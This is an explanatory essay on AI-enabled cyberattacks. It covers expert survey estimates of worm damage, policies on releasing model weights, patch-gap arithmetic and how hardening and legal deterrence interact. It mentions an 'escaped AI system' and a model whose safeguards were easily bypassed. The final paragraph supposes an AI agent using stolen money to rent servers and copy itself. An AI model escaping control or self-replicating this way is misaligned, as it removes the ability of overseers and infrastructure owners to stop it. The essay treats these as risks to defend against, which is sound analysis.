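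Respondents compared two situations. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 found that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an "elite exploit", similar to EternalBlue, within three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that developers released the models' weights without safeguards.

| Question | Effect of giving hackers this ability |
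|---|---|
| Expected damage from the first major worm, in the authors' risk model | About $1 billion to $10 billion more a year |
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, in the survey | About three times as high |
| Total expected damage a year, in the survey | Two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars |

The first figure is lower partly because it counts only one worm a year. Expected damage is an average over possible outcomes, so most of it may come from a small chance of a very large outbreak. The authors, the experts and the forecasters roughly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about what would cause it. Their estimates of the chance that at least one skilled criminal group would be willing to attack ranged from 4% to 90%, and they also differed widely about states. If the high estimates are right, the law is deterring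 few of the people who could release a worm, and better access to exploits would be very dangerous. If the low estimates are right, hobbyists may matter more than criminal groups.

Respondents were also asked about two policies. One was to keep the model's weights private and add safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. The other was to give trusted defenders unrestricted access for four months before publishing the weights. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought each policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed strongly about how much. They expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and several doubted four months would be enough for defenders. Some thought then publishing the weights would undo much of the benefit.

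AI has advanced faster than the respondents predicted. The median expert expected it to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti consider both dates conservative now that Mythos has arrived. They thought an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, might already be enough to give hackers this ability. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, whose safeguards were easy to get around, such a model may have been available by autumn 2026.

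### Hardening and its weak point

Unlike punishment, hardening computers works even when no one knows who the attacker is. A computer with no usable weakness resists a hobbyist, a Russian gang, an intelligence agency and an escaped AI system equally well. Hardening also protects the owner when an attacker has mistakenly lost control of what they released. AI can make hardening cheaper by searching for flaws and drafting patches, and early access to AI tools can let defenders do this before attackers have the same tools.

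The weak point is still the patch gap. Suppose defenders get a model four months, or about 120 days, before everyone else. They take 30 days to find the flaws, and vendors take 60 days to write and test the patches. Owners then have 30 days to install them. If only 1.5% of machines received the patch each day, the rate at which owners fixed infected machines in late July 2001 after Code Red, the share still vulnerable at the end would be:

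100% − 30 × 1.5% = 55%

With automatic updates, more than 80% of the computers in Microsoft's 2006 data had a patch within two days. The same head start would be enough for many ordinary PCs but not for machines that someone has to update by hand. A fifth month would reduce the 55% to 10% if patching continued at the same rate, but it would probably slow down because some owners never install patches.

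Finding flaws faster could make things worse for those owners. Attackers already study patches to find the flaws they fix, and AI can speed up that work too. If defenders find thousands of flaws at once, a hospital that can test only a few patches a week will fall behind. Separating networks and removing shared passwords will often do more to protect the hospital's machines, and cheap devices that never receive updates, than finding another flaw.

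### Where each strategy needs the other

Defenders keep their head start only while the developer keeps the weights private and no competitor publishes an equally capable model. Anthropic could decide on its own who used Mythos Preview, but not when a Chinese developer would publish something similar. A legal limit on releasing weights, preferably in several countries, would make such delays more reliable, though it would help little if vendors and owners did not use the time to patch.

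The law can also require hardening where the market does not provide it. British rules on default passwords apply to manufacturers, who are easier to find than worm authors and have a business to protect. A similar rule could require automatic security updates for any device able to run part of an AI model. Courts can order hosting companies to disconnect infected GPU servers, and public agencies can pay for patches to software that nobody maintains.

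Hardening, in turn, makes deterrence more useful. In this example, 1,000 people would each release a replicator this year if there were no law. The table gives the chance of at least one major outbreak, assuming that each release succeeds or fails independently. All the figures are invented.

| Share of releases that cause a major outbreak | Law deters nobody | Law deters 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
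| 1% | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1% |

When one release in ten succeeds, a law that deters 900 of the 1,000 people makes almost no difference to the chance of an outbreak. Once hardening has reduced the success rate to one in 1,000, the same law cuts that chance from 63% to 10%. This calculation assumes that releases succeed or fail independently, but a newly discovered flaw in Windows could make many succeed in the same week. A criminal law would also prevent accidental escapes only if it made developers more careful.

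Patching cannot stop a system that doesn't need to break in. An AI agent with stolen money could rent a server, install a copy of itself and then rent another, even if every computer involved were fully up to date. To stop it, cloud companies would have to notice the unusual customer, banks would have to block the payments, and a court might have to order a foreign provider to close the account.
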